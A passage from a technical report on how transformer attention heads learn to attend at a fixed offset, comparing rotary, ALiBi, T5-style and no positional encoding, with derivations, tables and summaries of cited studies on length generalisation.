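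In 20 to 35 percent of random draws, some query-key matrix would have handled all the new positions correctly, but training provides no information for selecting it. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* studies a more favourable case, an idealised learner that penalises large weights and receives sufficiently long inputs, and characterises the functions this learner can identify even with learned absolute positions. Ordinary training on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens is far from these conditions.

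### A shared direction, turned to the target

A rotary head has no untrained position vectors. Its logits depend on position only through the offset, so the logits it learned for offsets 0 to 15 stay the same in longer sequences. It could still fail at length 48, where offsets 16 to 47 appear for the first time and one of them could have a higher logit than the target. In the experiments, however, the target had the highest average attention weight in every run at every length.

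To see why, average over token content. Let $m_Q$ be the mean query and $m_K$ the mean key before rotation. Tokens at different positions are independent here, so the expected logit at offset $\Delta$ depends only on these means:

$$\mathbb E[s\sqrt d] = m_Q^\top R^{-\Delta}\, m_K$$

Suppose now that the mean query is the mean key turned back by $K$ steps, $m_Q = R^{-K} m_K$. The expected score becomes

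$$m_K^\top R^{\,K-\Delta}\, m_K = \sum_r |m_{K,r}|^2 \cos\big(\theta_r(\Delta-K)\big)$$

where $m_{K,r}$ is the part of the mean key in rotary pair $r$. This is the same sum of cosines as in the earlier constructions, and it peaks at the target. Singh and colleagues call the shared direction the carrier. It is the arrangement of the four-token head at the start, with tokens now free to differ from the mean.

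They also prove a converse, that at offset $K$ the profile reaches the largest value its strengths allow only if every active pair has exactly this alignment. They conclude that the geometry is forced, but a head only needs to give the target a higher logit than the other offsets. It can do this with some pairs misaligned, as the trained heads do.

| Offset $K$ | Shared part of keys | Shared part of queries | Cosine with the key turned back by $K$ | Cosine with the unturned key | Peak of the shared profile |
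|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.71 | Offset 0 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.07 | Offset 2 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | −0.40 | Offset 3 |

The shared part is the squared length of the mean divided by the average squared length, which is similar to the measure Cheng and colleagues applied to slash-dominant heads in language models. Singh and colleagues compare it with a baseline of 1/64, for a random direction. With 20 symbols, 1/20 is a fairer baseline, because the squared length of the mean of 20 independent random vectors is about 1/20 of their average squared length. The measured values are far above both baselines.

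The unturned cosines also show that much of the heads' strength is in the fast, high-frequency pairs. If the strength were equal in all 32 pairs, turning the mean key back by two steps would leave it with a cosine of 0.88 to its original direction, because most pairs barely move. The measured cosine is 0.07. Fast pairs also dominate the previous-token heads of Gemma and Llama 3.

The carrier forms early in training, with the shared part of the keys rising from 0.04 to 0.74 by step 200, one twentieth of the way through, and levelling off near 0.80. Over the same 200 steps, the strongest single direction in the query-key matrix grows from 10 to 50 percent of the matrix's squared size. In the theorem of Cheng and colleagues, every token vector contains a common part from the start, but here the vectors start out random and training creates the common part.

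Why training reaches this solution is an open question. Singh and colleagues describe the solution but not how training gets there, and they don't prove that Adam must reach it. One plausible reason is that the target's offset doesn't depend on the tokens, so the part of each update that all tokens share adds up across a batch, while the parts specific to particular symbols partly cancel. Their logs are consistent with this explanation but are not a test of it.

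### The exception at offset 1

The head with $K$ = 1 works differently. Its mean query and mean key are nearly parallel without rotation, and their profile peaks at offset 0. That profile alone would make each token attend mostly to itself, but the trained head attends most to the previous token.

Token content makes the difference. Write the query as $m_Q + \xi'$ and the key as $m_K + \xi$, where $\xi'$ and $\xi$ depend on the symbol and average to zero. Between two different positions the content parts are independent and drop out of the average. At offset 0 the query and the key come from the same token, so a term survives:

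$$\mathbb E[s\sqrt d] = m_Q^\top m_K + \mathbb E[\xi'^\top \xi]$$

Training can make the last term strongly negative by pointing the content part of each symbol's query away from that of its key. The logit at offset 0 then drops below the one at offset 1, leaving the previous token with the largest logit. No similar solution works for $K$ = 2, because the head would also have to suppress the token at offset 1, whose symbol is unrelated to the attending token's.

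The shortcut's drawback is that the penalty should also apply to any other visible token with the same symbol as the attending one, and one time in twenty this includes the target. The blurred previous-token heads of GPT-2 small have the same weakness when a token occurs twice in a row.

Offset 1 also extrapolates worst. At length 48, the rotary model scores 0.83 for $K$ = 1 and 1.00 for $K$ = 2. At length 60, the one-head rotary models of Han and colleagues likewise score 0.87 on the previous token and 1.00 on the token five places back. A preference for the nearest unsuppressed offset is evidently less robust than a profile centred on the target.

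### How attention thins out as sequences grow

The highest logit can stay on the target while the target's attention weight falls. The minimum weight given earlier for a fixed margin follows from dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the target's exponential:

$$a_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne\text{target}} e^{-(s_{\text{target}}-s_j)}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1+(L-1)\,e^{-m}}$$

where $m$ is the margin. Every competitor trails by at least $m$, so each of the $L-1$ terms in the sum is at most $e^{-m}$. With a margin of 5, $e^{-m}$ is 0.0067. The bound is 0.91 at length 16 and 0.13 at length 1,024.

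The margin here must be measured on the logits the softmax receives. Singh and colleagues write the bound with scores from before the division by $\sqrt d$, which are eight times larger at width 64, so their formula needs that division restored. The margin can also shrink as sequences grow, if a new offset has a score closer to the peak than any earlier one.

The measured margin for $K$ = 2 was 2.30. The table compares the bound for that margin with the attention weights of the trained model and of a model in which four heads share the same total width.

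| Length | Lower bound, one head | Measured, one head | Measured, four heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 24 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 32 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 48 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

The bound holds but is loose, because it is calculated as if every competitor were as close as the closest one. If the two offsets next to the target scored 2.30 below it and all others were negligible, the target would get a weight of 0.83, which is the measured value at short lengths. The decline at longer lengths comes from the combined weight of many distant tokens, each of which gets very little.

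Singh and colleagues fit this decline with $1/a_{\text{target}} = \alpha + c(L-1)$. For $K$ = 2 they find $\alpha$ = 1.06 and $c$ = 0.0067, so each extra token reduces the target's attention as much as a competitor whose logit is 5 below the target's. If the fit held at length 1,024, the target would keep about 13 percent of the attention, but they tested lengths only up to 48. For $K$ = 1 the rate $c$ is 0.0220, more than three times as high, which is consistent with that head's lower accuracy.

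Accuracy falls later than the attention weight on the target. The target's symbol always gets the largest share if the target's weight is above one half, and can often get it with less, because the remaining weight is spread over 20 symbols. The model with $K$ = 2 therefore still scores 1.00 at length 48, where its weight on the target is 0.69.

More frequencies slow the decline. $c$ is 0.0171 at width 32, 0.0070 at width 64 and 0.0004 at width 128. Splitting the width among four heads leaves each with 8 pairs instead of 32, and attention spreads out sooner. Longer training sequences also slow the decline, and $c$ falls to 0.0021 with training lengths of 8 to 32. The comparisons of width and training length use one run each.

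Some thinning is unavoidable in a rotary head with bounded inputs. Rotation preserves a vector's length, so if queries and keys have bounded lengths, all logits lie between some $-B$ and $B$. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) gives the resulting upper limit on any attention weight as $e^{2B}/t$ for a token that sees $t$ positions. With logits between −2.5 and 2.5, the largest possible margin is 5 and the limit at 1,024 positions is 0.145, close to the lower bound of 0.13 for the same margin.

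The margin has to grow with the logarithm of the length to keep the target's weight steady, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also derives. Keeping the weight at 0.91 as the length grows from 16 to 1,024 requires raising the margin from 5 to 9.2. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers one remedy for retrieval from very long inputs: multiplying all logits by a constant times the logarithm of the length. If the original logits don't change, a margin of 5 at length 16 then becomes 12.5 at length 1,024, and the target keeps over 99 percent of the attention.

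Another remedy is to replace the softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses a family of alternatives that give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. Adding such tokens then leaves the attention pattern unchanged, whereas under a softmax every added token reduces the weight on the others.

### ALiBi and T5-style bias on the same task

If relative position is what matters, offsets learned with other relative encodings should also carry over to longer sequences. Singh and colleagues tested this with ALiBi's fixed linear penalty and with a T5-style bias. With ALiBi, accuracy is about 0.97 at all lengths for $K$ = 1, but only 0.11 to 0.13 for $K$ = 2, because the model keeps attending to offset 1.

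The success at $K$ = 1 seems to contradict a proof by Han and colleagues. In a head that uses position alone, ALiBi's logit is linear in the attended token's position, so the head can favour only the attending token itself or the first token in the sequence. The previous token lies between these two, so it can never have the highest logit.

The proof leaves out token content, which can get around the problem as it does in the rotary head with $K$ = 1. Suppose the head gives a content score of $-c$ to any token with the same symbol as the attending token and 0 to all others, and the penalty has slope $\mu$ per token. The attending token then has a logit of $-c$. If the two tokens before it have different symbols from it, their logits are $-\mu$ for the nearer one and $-2\mu$ for the other, so the previous token has the highest logit when $c > \mu$. With $K$ = 2, the head would also have to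 lower the logit at offset 1, which neither content nor a linear penalty can do.

ALiBi's linear penalty also prevents attention to the previous token from vanishing as the sequence grows. Ignoring repeated symbols, once the head has suppressed the attending token, each token further back gets $e^{-\mu}$ times the weight of the token after it, where $\mu$ is the slope. The sum of these weights converges, so the previous token's weight approaches $1-e^{-\mu}$ as the sequence grows, or 0.39 for a slope of 1/2. The upper limit for bounded logits does not apply because the penalty grows without limit.

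Although the one-head ALiBi models of Han and colleagues had access to token content, they scored only 0.18 on the previous token at length 60. The fixed slope may be the reason. The rule of Press and colleagues starts the slopes for $n$ heads at $2^{-8/n}$, which is 1/256 for a single head. With a slope that gentle, the previous token's weight could not stay much above 0.004 on long sequences, even if the model perfectly suppressed the attending token. With four heads, the same rule gives slopes up to 1/4, and the two-layer, four-head models did solve the task. Neither group reports the slope of its single head, so this explanation is a guess.

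By contrast, the T5-style bias learned both $K$ = 1 and $K$ = 2, but its accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.44 at length 48, where rotary encoding stayed at 1.00. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) explains that the bias can peak at a small offset because offsets such as 1 and 2 can have separate learned numbers.

Singh and colleagues attribute the faster decline to the single number shared by all distant offsets. Tokens at those offsets all score below the target by the same amount, so each new one takes an equal share of attention. Training could make the shared number very negative, but the gradient pushing it down is small once the head answers correctly on 16 tokens. The fixed frequencies of a rotary head tend to lower its profile at distant offsets, even without training there.

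### Removing the softmax

A last control keeps rotary encoding but replaces the softmax with linear attention, in which each token's weight is its logit divided by the sequence length. With width 64 and $K$ = 2, this model scores 0.96 at length 16 but 0.07 at length 48, while the softmax model scores 1.00 at both lengths. The linear-attention model does not form a carrier. The shared part of its keys is 0.07, and the cosine between its mean query and rotated mean key is 0.11.

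The linear model fails even though its logits still depend only on the offset, which confirms that this property is not enough. To copy the target cleanly, linear attention needs logits near zero at every other offset. A profile from 32 pairs has 64 adjustable numbers, but training covers only 16 offsets. The selected solution is a set of cosines that nearly cancel at the 15 unwanted offsets but need not cancel at offset 30.

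Singh and colleagues argue that the softmax removes this freedom by making all positions compete for attention. That can't be the whole explanation, because the logit at offset 30 is missing from the training loss in both models. The softmax does change what counts as a good solution, since the other logits only have to be well below the target's, not zero. The most efficient way to raise the target's logit is to align all the cosines at the target offset, which also leaves the logits fairly low far from it.

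Linear attention can succeed with a different relative encoding. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, proved an earlier theorem on relative and learned absolute positions. Their sequences consist of random vectors $x_i$, and the correct output at each position combines the vector there with its two neighbours:

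$$y_i = \theta^\top\big(\alpha x_i + \beta\,(x_{i-1}+x_{i+1})\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a hidden direction. During training, only the first $n_1$ positions contain data and the rest are zero, but during testing every position does. The model has no causal mask.

With absolute positions, the weight between positions $i$ and $r$ is the product $p_i^\top p_r$. The vectors for positions beyond $n_1$ receive no gradient, and weight decay shrinks them to zero, so the model outputs zero at those positions. Singh and colleagues describe the same failure for softmax attention. With relative positions, each offset $k$ has its own weight $a_k$, which is shared by $n_1-|k|$ pairs of positions. Gradient descent brings $a_0$ to α, $a_{-1}$ and $a_1$ to β, and all other weights to zero.

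In the relative model of Sabbaghi and colleagues, the parameters for offsets that never occur in training also decay to zero, which is the correct value in linear attention. A rotary head cannot set its logits at these offsets separately, because the same cosines determine its logits at all offsets. This explains why the relative model extrapolates while the linear rotary model does not.

They also tested whether absolute positions would work with shifted training data, an approach similar to the random starting positions that helped sinusoidal models. Every position vector then receives a gradient, but the model still fails. The proof treats the simplest case, in which β is zero and each example has data at a single position. Gradient descent then changes each vector's length until $p_i^\top p_i = \alpha$, but never changes its direction. The products between different positions should be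 zero, but they remain random because they depend on the vectors' starting directions. With 51 positions and 200 dimensions, their combined contribution to the squared error is about $0.25\,\alpha^2$.

With sinusoids, the same matrix relates every pair of positions at a given offset, so the model learns something about all of them from a shifted example. Learned vectors have no such shared matrix, and pairs of positions too far apart to appear in the same example get no training. Sabbaghi and colleagues found the same difficulty when they trained six-layer transformers to add numbers of up to 5 digits. With learned vectors for relative positions, the models could add numbers approaching 50 digits. A model trained with absolute positions and shifted copies of the training sums got 99.7 percent of shifted sums right but only 81 percent of ordinary 10-digit sums.

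## How the causal mask supplies position when no encoding is given

Each model in those comparisons received position explicitly, as a vector, a rotation or a bias. A NoPE transformer has only the causal mask, which isn't enough for a single head to attend at a fixed offset without help from earlier layers. Barbero and colleagues prove this using a start marker followed by the same token twice.

### Why one head is not enough

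The third token should attend to the second. Without an encoding, though, two copies of a token have the same key, so the third token gives itself and its predecessor the same logit. Its weight on the predecessor is

$$a_{32} = \frac{1}{2 + e^{\,s_{31}-s_{33}}} < \frac12$$

Larger weights don't help, because they raise both logits equally. In a run of $r$ identical tokens, the last one can give its predecessor at most $1/r$ of its attention.

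The problem arises even when no token repeats. In "a b c" the last token should attend to b, and in "b a c" it should attend to a. In a first-layer NoPE head, the logits for a and b are unchanged between the two sequences, so the previous token gets at most half the attention in at least one of them.

Both examples assume that the head reads the token vectors directly. Suppose instead that an earlier head has attended evenly to all visible tokens. In the sequence with the start marker, the marker makes up half of that head's output at the second token and a third at the third token. The two copies then have different vectors, so a later head can give them different keys.

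This works only because the marker differs from the other tokens. If all tokens in a sequence are identical, the mixes are identical too. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that every head in every layer of a NoPE transformer then attends uniformly. A rotary head can still favour the previous token in such a sequence, because its rotations don't depend on the tokens.

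The impossibility result therefore means that a previous-token head in a NoPE model can form only in the second layer or later, using whatever position signal the first layer provides. Gemma 7B, by contrast, has one in its first layer.

### Counting tokens with an average

Kazemnejad and colleagues show how the first layer can provide an exact signal. Every token vector has a 1 in its first entry, and only the start marker has a 1 in its second entry. One head computes its keys from the first entry, so all keys are equal and attention is uniform. It computes its values from the second entry, so the marker contributes 1 and every other token contributes 0. With the marker counted as position 1, the head's output at position $t$ is

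$$\frac1t\,(1 + 0 + \dots + 0) = \frac1t$$

The feedforward layer then converts $1/t$ into $t$. Kazemnejad and colleagues justify this step by the universal approximation theorem, by which a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function. Barbero and colleagues consider that reliance a practical limitation. Width is a modest requirement, since a network with about 100 hidden units can join the right answers for 100 positions with straight lines. The harder requirement is accuracy, because neighbouring positions soon have almost the same signal:

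| Position $t$ | Signal at $t$ | Signal at $t+1$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5000 | 0.3333 | 0.1667 |
| 10 | 0.1000 | 0.0909 | 0.0091 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001000 | 0.000999 | 0.000001 |

The signals at positions $t$ and $t+1$ differ by $1/(t(t+1))$, so the feedforward layer has to magnify differences by about $t^2$, which magnifies errors by the same factor. Slightly uneven attention is enough to produce the wrong position. If the content of a text lowers the logits of the other 99 tokens by 0.01 relative to the marker's, position 100 produces a signal of 0.0101, which the network decodes as position 99.

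There is also no reason to expect the conversion to work beyond the training length. A piecewise-linear feedforward layer extends its last linear piece. If the layer was exact up to position 20, it outputs $39 - 380/t$ for each later position $t$. This gives 29.5 for position 40 and never exceeds 39.

### From a slope to a peak

The second theorem of Kazemnejad and colleagues states that later layers can implement a relative encoding, with a logit that is the sum of a content term and a function of the offset. The proof constructs one such function. The attending token $i$ has the query $(1, -i)$, the attended token $j$ has the key $(j, 1)$, and their product is

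$$1\cdot j + (-i)\cdot 1 = -(i-j)$$

This is ALiBi's linear penalty. The attention score is highest at offset 0, so a token attends most to itself. With a slope of 1, a token late in a sequence gives itself 63 percent of the attention and its predecessor 23 percent. The construction biases attention by distance but does not place the peak at a chosen distance.

Kazemnejad and colleagues remark that the feedforward layer could write other functions of position, allowing more complex schemes, but they don't work one out. A peak at offset $k$ needs a logit that rises and then falls as $j$ increases, and the simplest candidate is a downward parabola:

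$$-c\,(i-k-j)^2 = 2c(i-k)\,j - c\,j^2 - c(i-k)^2$$

The last term is the same for every attended token, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining terms are the dot product of the query $(2c(i-k),\, -c)$ and the key $(j,\, j^2)$. The first construction already supplies the position and the constant that the query needs. The key also needs the squared position, which the feedforward layer has to add as one more feature. The offset $k$ appears only in the query's weight on the constant, so changing that one weight moves the head's attention peak.

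For example, token 6 with $k$ = 2 and $c$ = 1 has the query (8, −1):

| Attended token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (3, 9) | (4, 16) | (5, 25) | (6, 36) |
| Logit | 7 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 12 |

The logits peak at token 4, and the margin is $c$. They fall off so quickly on either side that distant tokens receive almost no attention, and with $c$ = 5.3 the target receives 99 percent of the attention at any sequence length.

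The parabola avoids the thinning of attention seen in rotary heads by using numbers that grow without limit. At position 100, with an offset of 1 and $c$ = 5.3, the target's logit is about 51,945 before the common term cancels, and its neighbours' logits are 5.3 lower. In the standard 16-bit format, representable numbers of that size are 32 apart, so storing the logits that way would erase the peak.

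The position estimates have to be accurate too. If the query's estimate is off by $e$ positions, the margin shrinks to $c(1-2|e|)$, and an error of more than half a position moves the peak to the wrong token. At position 100, the head can therefore tolerate an error of only about 0.00005 in the $1/t$ signal. In the extrapolation example above, a head tuned to offset 1 would compute a target of 28.5 at position 40. The closest match is position 36, four tokens back instead of one.

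The feedforward layer could keep the features small by writing sines and cosines of the position. The later head could then use the shift matrix that solves the problem for sinusoidal encodings, though its attention scores would also nearly repeat at distant offsets. In either version, training has to produce a counting head, a conversion of its output and a head that uses the result, which is one reason to expect slow growth.

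### What fixed precision rules out

These constructions work up to any chosen length with enough numerical precision. The outcome changes if precision is fixed first and the same weights must handle every length. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, determine exactly what NoPE transformers with any number of layers can compute under that condition. They assume ordinary softmax attention and a strict mask, under which a token can't attend to itself. They also show that the usual mask is no more powerful.

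Such a transformer can express exactly the properties definable in a small logic. The logic has tests for which symbol is at a position, the connectives "and" and "not", and an operator meaning "at some earlier position". It has no operator meaning "at the position just before". *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) notes that such a transformer can't express even the property that a string's last symbol is "a".

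Li and Cotterell's equivalent description of the logic shows why. The logic has the same power as automata that never return to a state after leaving it. An automaton that tracks whether the latest symbol was "a" must switch between "yes" and "no" as it reads "abab", so it must revisit states. A previous-token head that worked at every length would let a transformer determine at the end marker whether the last symbol was "a", so no such head can exist at fixed precision.

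In practice the limit takes effect gradually. Li and Cotterell's proof relies on the fact that a softmax with limited precision can have only a bounded number of nonzero weights. In the 16-bit format, a uniform weight of $1/t$ rounds to zero only after tens of millions of tokens, but some neighbouring values of $1/t$ round to the same number by about position 1,500. In bfloat16, a coarser format common in training, this starts at about position 190.

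Li and Cotterell also trained transformers on a range of formal languages. The models generalised perfectly to longer strings for every language the logic can express. For the other languages, they consistently made errors on longer strings, whatever the learning rate or random seed. This agrees with the tests by Jerad and colleagues, where NoPE usually did worse than rotary encoding at recognising strings that end in "a".

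### Position signals in trained models

None of this shows what gradient descent does with the mask. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv et al., 2022) compared language models trained with and without encodings on ordinary text. At 1.3 billion parameters and 1,024 tokens, the model without encodings reached a perplexity of 13.10, against 13.05 with learned absolute vectors, 12.93 with sinusoids and 12.51 with ALiBi.

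This result depends on the causal mask. Haviv and colleagues also trained masked language models, which fill in missing words and let every token attend in both directions. Without an encoding, such a model had a perplexity of 147, compared with about 4 with any of the three encodings.

To find out what position information the NoPE model contained, they trained a probe at each layer. Each probe was a small separate network that predicted a token's absolute position from its vector. The probe on the first layer's input did no better than random guessing. Within four layers the probes could estimate position, and by the middle layers they did about as well as probes on the model with learned position vectors. Their predictions were most accurate near the start of the sequence and became less precise further on.

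One would expect this pattern from a $1/t$ signal. Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the model estimates how many tokens each token can attend to, and Kazemnejad and colleagues later gave an explicit construction that does this. But the probe doesn't identify the mechanism. It also measures success by the average distance from the true position, and an estimate that is a few positions off can score well and still be useless for finding the previous token.

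In another test, Haviv and colleagues shuffled all the tokens before a chosen one and measured how well the model predicted what came next. The average loss rose from about 4 to about 11. They conclude that the model uses the position information it acquires. The test shows that the model's predictions depend on token order, but shuffling would disrupt any mechanism sensitive to order, including one that never represents absolute position.

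The signal doesn't require a special first token. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) found it in transformers with random, untrained weights, in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*. If a head attends evenly to the $t$ tokens visible at position $t$, and their value vectors are unrelated, the vectors partly cancel when averaged, and the variance of the average's entries shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. A later layer could in principle recover the position from the size of the output. Chi and colleagues found that the shrinkage persisted in a fully trained model.

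*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) casts doubt on the idea that the causal mask can simulate a positional encoding. Its experiments use training data in which useful information tends to be at particular positions. Models with sinusoidal or rotary encoding learned to favour either end of the sequence, but NoPE models with a causal mask learned to favour only the beginning. The paper argues that if the mask could simulate an encoding, the NoPE models should have learned a preference for any location.

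This is evidence about the solution gradient descent finds, so it doesn't contradict Kazemnejad and colleagues' theorem. A positional signal that is sharpest near the start of the sequence would also make preferences for early positions the easiest to learn.

### Similar vectors for nearby tokens

Absolute position is not the only thing a causal average carries. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, point out that nearby tokens average over nearly the same set of earlier tokens, so their outputs are similar. For uniform attention over unrelated value vectors of equal length, the cosine similarity between the outputs at positions $i$ and $i-\Delta$ is

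$$\frac{1/i}{\sqrt{1/i}\,\sqrt{1/(i-\Delta)}} = \sqrt{\frac{i-\Delta}{i}}$$

The numerator of the similarity is the dot product of the two averages, which share $i-\Delta$ tokens, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. At position 10, the similarity is 0.95 at offset 1 and 0.71 at offset 5. A head that gives higher logits to similar vectors would therefore favour recent tokens without computing a position number.

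Zuo and colleagues measure this with an adjacency score. For each token, they compute how often, across all pairs of visible tokens, the nearer one has the more similar vector. Vectors with no such order score about 0.5. They trained six-layer models with 10.6 million parameters on four tasks that depend on position: adding numbers, reversing a string of digits, finding where a digit first occurs, and working out how a string has been reordered.

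In untrained models, the score rises from about 0.5 for the token embeddings to at least 0.97 after one layer of causal attention. Models with non-causal attention don't show this pattern. The pattern also disappears if the starting weights are ten times larger than usual. The score after the first layer is then only 0.55, presumably because attention is too uneven for neighbouring averages to overlap much.

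The table compares the scores in trained models with the same score for the order of the vectors' variances, the signal Chi and colleagues proposed.

| Task | Similarity, layer 1 | Similarity, layer 2 | Similarity, layer 6 | Variance, layer 2 | Variance, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Reversal | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Finding a digit | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
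| Reordering | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.43 |

The similarity pattern is present before training. Training mostly preserves it in the early layers and weakens it in the later ones, where untrained models still score 0.99 or more. Training preserves the order of the variances less well, and by the last layer that order is close to chance on two of the tasks.

Zuo and colleagues found a similar result with probes, which they trained on sequences of the digits 5 to 9 and tested on the digits 0 to 4 so that a probe couldn't succeed by memorising tokens. In almost every layer, the best predictor of a token's position was the similarity between its vector and the vector at the last position. In untrained models, the vectors themselves were the worst predictor. An untrained network thus contains relative information about position but no fixed code for each position.

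The adjacency score is limited as evidence for fixed-offset attention because it counts only which of two similarities is larger, so it can be near 1 even when the differences are too small for a head to use. The sequences were also short, with at most 22 input tokens in the four tasks and 32 in the probing experiments. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that neither similarity nor variance can fully explain how their models reached 100 percent accuracy on tasks that require exact positions.

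### Local layers keep the signal from fading

On longer sequences, the averages become almost indistinguishable. At position 1,000, outputs ten tokens apart share 99 percent of their inputs. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso et al., 2026) studies hybrid models that avoid this by alternating global NoPE layers with sliding-window layers, in which each token attends only to the last $w$ tokens. Some recent large models have a similar structure. Kimi K3, for instance, alternates global NoPE layers with a form of gated linear attention, in which the influence of older tokens gradually decays.

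Two windows of length $w$ offset by $\Delta \le w$ tokens share $w-\Delta$ tokens. Under the same assumptions as before, the similarity of their averages is $1-\Delta/w$ up to offset $w$ and zero beyond it. The similarity doesn't depend on where the windows are in the sequence.

| Offset | Global attention, 20 visible tokens | Global attention, 1,000 visible tokens | Window of 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
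| 1 | 0.975 | 0.9995 | 0.984 |
| 10 | 0.707 | 0.995 | 0.844 |
| 64 | – | 0.967 | 0 |

Dawes and colleagues trained models with 120 million and 350 million parameters on sequences of 8,192 tokens, with windows from 64 to 4,096 tokens. At initialization, the sliding-window outputs had the expected similarity profile, which was the same early and late in the sequence. The global attention outputs lost most of their resolution as the sequence grew.

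For this similarity to affect a global NoPE layer, the layer's logits have to depend on it. The average logit at offset $\Delta$ is

$$\ell(\Delta) = \mathbb E\big[x_i^\top M\, x_{i-\Delta}\big]$$

where $M$ is the head's query-key matrix, including the usual scaling. If $M$ were a multiple of the identity, the logits would follow the similarity of the vectors. At the start of training, the query and key matrices are random and independent, so $M$ averages to zero and the logits have almost no preference for recent tokens.

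The vectors therefore have a recency pattern before training, and the logits acquire one as gradient descent aligns the query and key matrices with it. In the 350-million-parameter models, this happened very early in training. The pattern in the vectors grew stronger from layer to layer, while the one in the logits rose in the first few layers and then levelled off.

Neighbouring words in natural text tend to be related, which could by itself produce some of this recency pattern. Dawes and colleagues therefore repeated the measurements on tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The vectors still had the pattern, which supports the view that it comes from the architecture. The pattern carried over to the logits less consistently than it did with natural text.

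Smaller windows gave a steeper pattern in the vectors and a lower loss. When the sliding-window layers had no encoding either, training broke down for large windows, and the average logits of the global layers alternated between strongly favoring near tokens and strongly favoring distant ones. Dawes and colleagues take this as a sign that the models need a clear recency signal, but caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the signal's effect on the loss. Haviv and colleagues had trained purely global NoPE models on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens without such a breakdown, so the difficulty may depend on sequence length or on details of the set-up.

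In most of the hybrid models, the sliding-window layers used rotary encoding, so they could form previous-token heads and pass the copied information to the global layers. The global layers would then have less need to attend at a precise offset themselves, so a good overall loss is only weak evidence that they could learn to do so.

### A preference for recent tokens or a sharp offset

In all these accounts, position comes from causal averaging, and a model has usable positional information after the first few layers. Haviv and colleagues recover absolute positions, while Zuo and colleagues find relative information in the similarities between vectors. The same average can carry both kinds of information, since its size depends on how many tokens it includes and its direction depends on which tokens they are.

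Dawes and colleagues cite earlier work in which Krishna Puvvada and colleagues used probes to recover absolute position from purely global NoPE models, but could not recover it from hybrid models. That fits the window calculation, in which every full window averages the same number of tokens.

None of the experiments shows a NoPE head attending sharply at a fixed offset. The probes and adjacency scores measure information in the vectors, not where any head attends. Dawes and colleagues measure logits, but they average them over all heads in a layer, which would hide a single sharp head among many blurred ones. Their profiles also begin at offset 1, so they can't distinguish a head that prefers the previous token from one that attends mainly to the current token.

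Kazemnejad and colleagues provide more direct evidence by examining the attention of trained NoPE models. On addition problems with written-out steps, the models attended both to nearby tokens and to tokens far back, much like models with T5-style bias. This similarity is compatible with previous-token heads, but the measurement combines all layers and heads and divides each distance by the sequence length, which makes it hard to distinguish attention one token back from attention two tokens back.

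By itself, the similarity mechanism would produce logits that are highest at offset 0 and fall gradually with distance, because a vector is always most similar to itself. With a window of 64, each further token lowers the similarity by 1/64, so a head would have to multiply the similarity by 320 to raise the logit at offset 1 by 5 over the logit at offset 2. With global attention at position 1,000, the factor is about 10,000. Even then, the attending token itself would still have the highest logit unless something else suppressed it.

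GPT-2 small turns such a slope into a peak by passing the output of its blurred previous-token heads to a sharper head in a later layer. A NoPE model with enough layers might do the same, starting from the recency that causal averaging provides. But GPT-2 small also has learned position vectors, so it doesn't establish that gradient descent would find this mechanism with the mask alone.

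## Why fixed-offset heads form slowly without positional encodings

In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (December 2025), Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues argue that NoPE models, which get position information only from the causal mask, can represent position but are slow to learn to use it, because their attention barely depends on position at the start of training. Their method, DroPE, therefore trains a model with rotary encoding and removes the rotation near the end of training.

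### A score for attending by position

Gelberg and colleagues score an attention pattern by its positional bias. To define it for a given target pattern, choose a number $c_{ij}$ for every visible pair of tokens, positive where the pattern puts attention and negative elsewhere, so that each row adds up to zero. The bias is then

$$B_c = \frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j\le i} c_{ij}\,a_{ij}$$

For a previous-token head, set $c_{i,i-1}=1$ and give each of the other $i-1$ visible tokens $-1/(i-1)$. The first token has no predecessor and contributes nothing. Since each row of attention weights adds up to 1, the bias simplifies to

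$$B_{\text{prev}} = \frac1T\sum_{i=2}^{T}\frac{i\,a_{i,i-1}-1}{i-1}$$

Uniform attention gives $a_{i,i-1}=1/i$ and a bias of zero. A perfect previous-token head has a bias of $(T-1)/T$, which is 0.75 for four tokens. The four-token rotary head from the start of the report has a bias of 0.59.

The speed of learning depends on how this score changes with the weights. Its derivative with respect to a logit has the usual softmax form:

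$$w_{ij} = \frac1T\,a_{ij}\Big(c_{ij}-\sum_{l\le i}a_{il}c_{il}\Big)$$

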